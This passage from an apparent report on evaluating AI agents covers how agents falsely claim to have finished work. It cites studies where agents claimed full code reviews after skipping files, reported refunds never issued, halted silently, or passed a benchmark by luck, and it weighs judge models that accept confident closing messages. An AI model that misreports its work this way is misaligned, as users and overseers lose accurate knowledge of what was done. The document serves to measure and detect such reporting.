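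The researchers then compared each account with the record of tool calls. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. This share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

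The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which show what such reports can conceal.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.4 |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 76.8 |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0 |
| Missed files but claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2 |

The agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs hard to review thoroughly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem. These rates therefore won't apply to every task. A model classified the reports, but the coverage figures come directly from the tool calls.

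A false claim of completion doesn't show what the agent believed, and the researchers deliberately avoid inferring intent. The agent may have lost track of which files it had opened, or it may have had that information and claimed completion in its summary anyway. A tester could ask a copy of the agent which files remain unopened. If the copy lists them correctly, the agent probably hadn't lost track.

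Some false claims are easier to explain as honest mistakes. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done." The user's pull request tracked a different branch, so the changes never reached it. The agent had good evidence that each step had worked, but not that it had achieved the goal.

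False reports are also common in simulated customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by eight model families. In 616 of them, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund, and in 753 it acknowledged the failure or handed over. *MCAIR* (2026) notes that an agent can also complete a task without claiming to have done so, and an agent that doesn't realise it has finished may keep working.

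### Partial work, unknown feasibility and questions

Many runs only partly succeed. If the user wants a room and lunch for a workshop, and no caterer is available, the agent should book the room and tell her that lunch is missing. A tester can ask the three questions about each part separately, unless one part is useless without the other. If the user wouldn't hold the workshop without lunch, for example, the agent should ask her before it books anything.

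When nobody can establish whether a task is feasible, it shouldn't count towards either the false continue rate or the false stop rate. The tester can still judge whether the agent had enough evidence for its conclusion and reported what it had tried. Chen and colleagues also distinguish whether a task can be done from whether a particular agent can do it. An agent that honestly gives up on a task that is achievable but too hard for it makes a false stop by the definition above. Its user is still better off than if it had invented an answer, so it makes sense to report such cases separately.

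Stopping to ask is different from dropping the goal, because the agent can resume once it has an answer. *AgentAbstain* counts a request for clarification as correct abstention, but not a silent halt. Agents halted silently in 17.8% of the runs where they should have abstained. A question seems justified if the answer would change what the agent does and the agent can't find it without asking. The tester can simulate a user's reply and check whether the agent uses it.

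A message can also look like a handover without containing a question. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.7-Max had to carry out a whole research study. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had produced a hypothesis but no experiment code, and it ended with "Ready for your next instruction." The user had nothing to decide. A test that accepted every handover as a request for help would miss this false stop.

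### What the scheme adds and what it costs

The scheme's main advantage over separate false continue and false stop rates is that it helps a developer choose a remedy. Suppose two agents each continue with 20 of 25 infeasible tasks, a false continue rate of 80%. When asked, one recognises the obstacle in 18 of those 20 runs and the other in only two. An enforced rule that relies on the agent's own judgement could help the first agent a great deal but would rarely take effect for the second, which needs clearer evidence or a better check.

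The scheme also exposes lucky successes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test in which an agent that returns nothing passes, even though it can't look up information or interpret the ticket rules. Asking what the agent believed, or running a matched version in which it has to act, would show that it passed by luck.

These advantages require a lot of computation. Running each of 100 tasks once in its original form, once with each of three grounds, and once with each of three look-alikes takes 700 runs. Asking copies of each run ten questions adds 7,000 model calls, and forcing twenty continuations from each of fifty doubtful stops adds 1,000 partial runs. Dividing the results among eight combinations also leaves few runs in each, so the tester needs many more tasks to compare agents reliably.

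Having a model read the transcripts is cheaper but may not be accurate enough. In Advani's customer-service data, even with the full task specification, no judge model scored above 0.65 at distinguishing false claims of success from real ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple classifier trained on labelled runs reached 0.83 on new tasks, but someone first has to determine which of the training runs succeeded.

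Judges may do better at explaining failures that the tester already knows about. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model assign causes to failed runs. Its labels agreed with human ones at 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the comparison covered only 40 runs, and the human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.61, so even careful readers often disagree about why an agent failed.

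A sensible compromise is to check outcomes in the environment and measure both error rates on every task, but ask the three questions about only a sample of runs. The sample should include some correct stops, because the errors will not include runs where the agent stopped correctly by luck.
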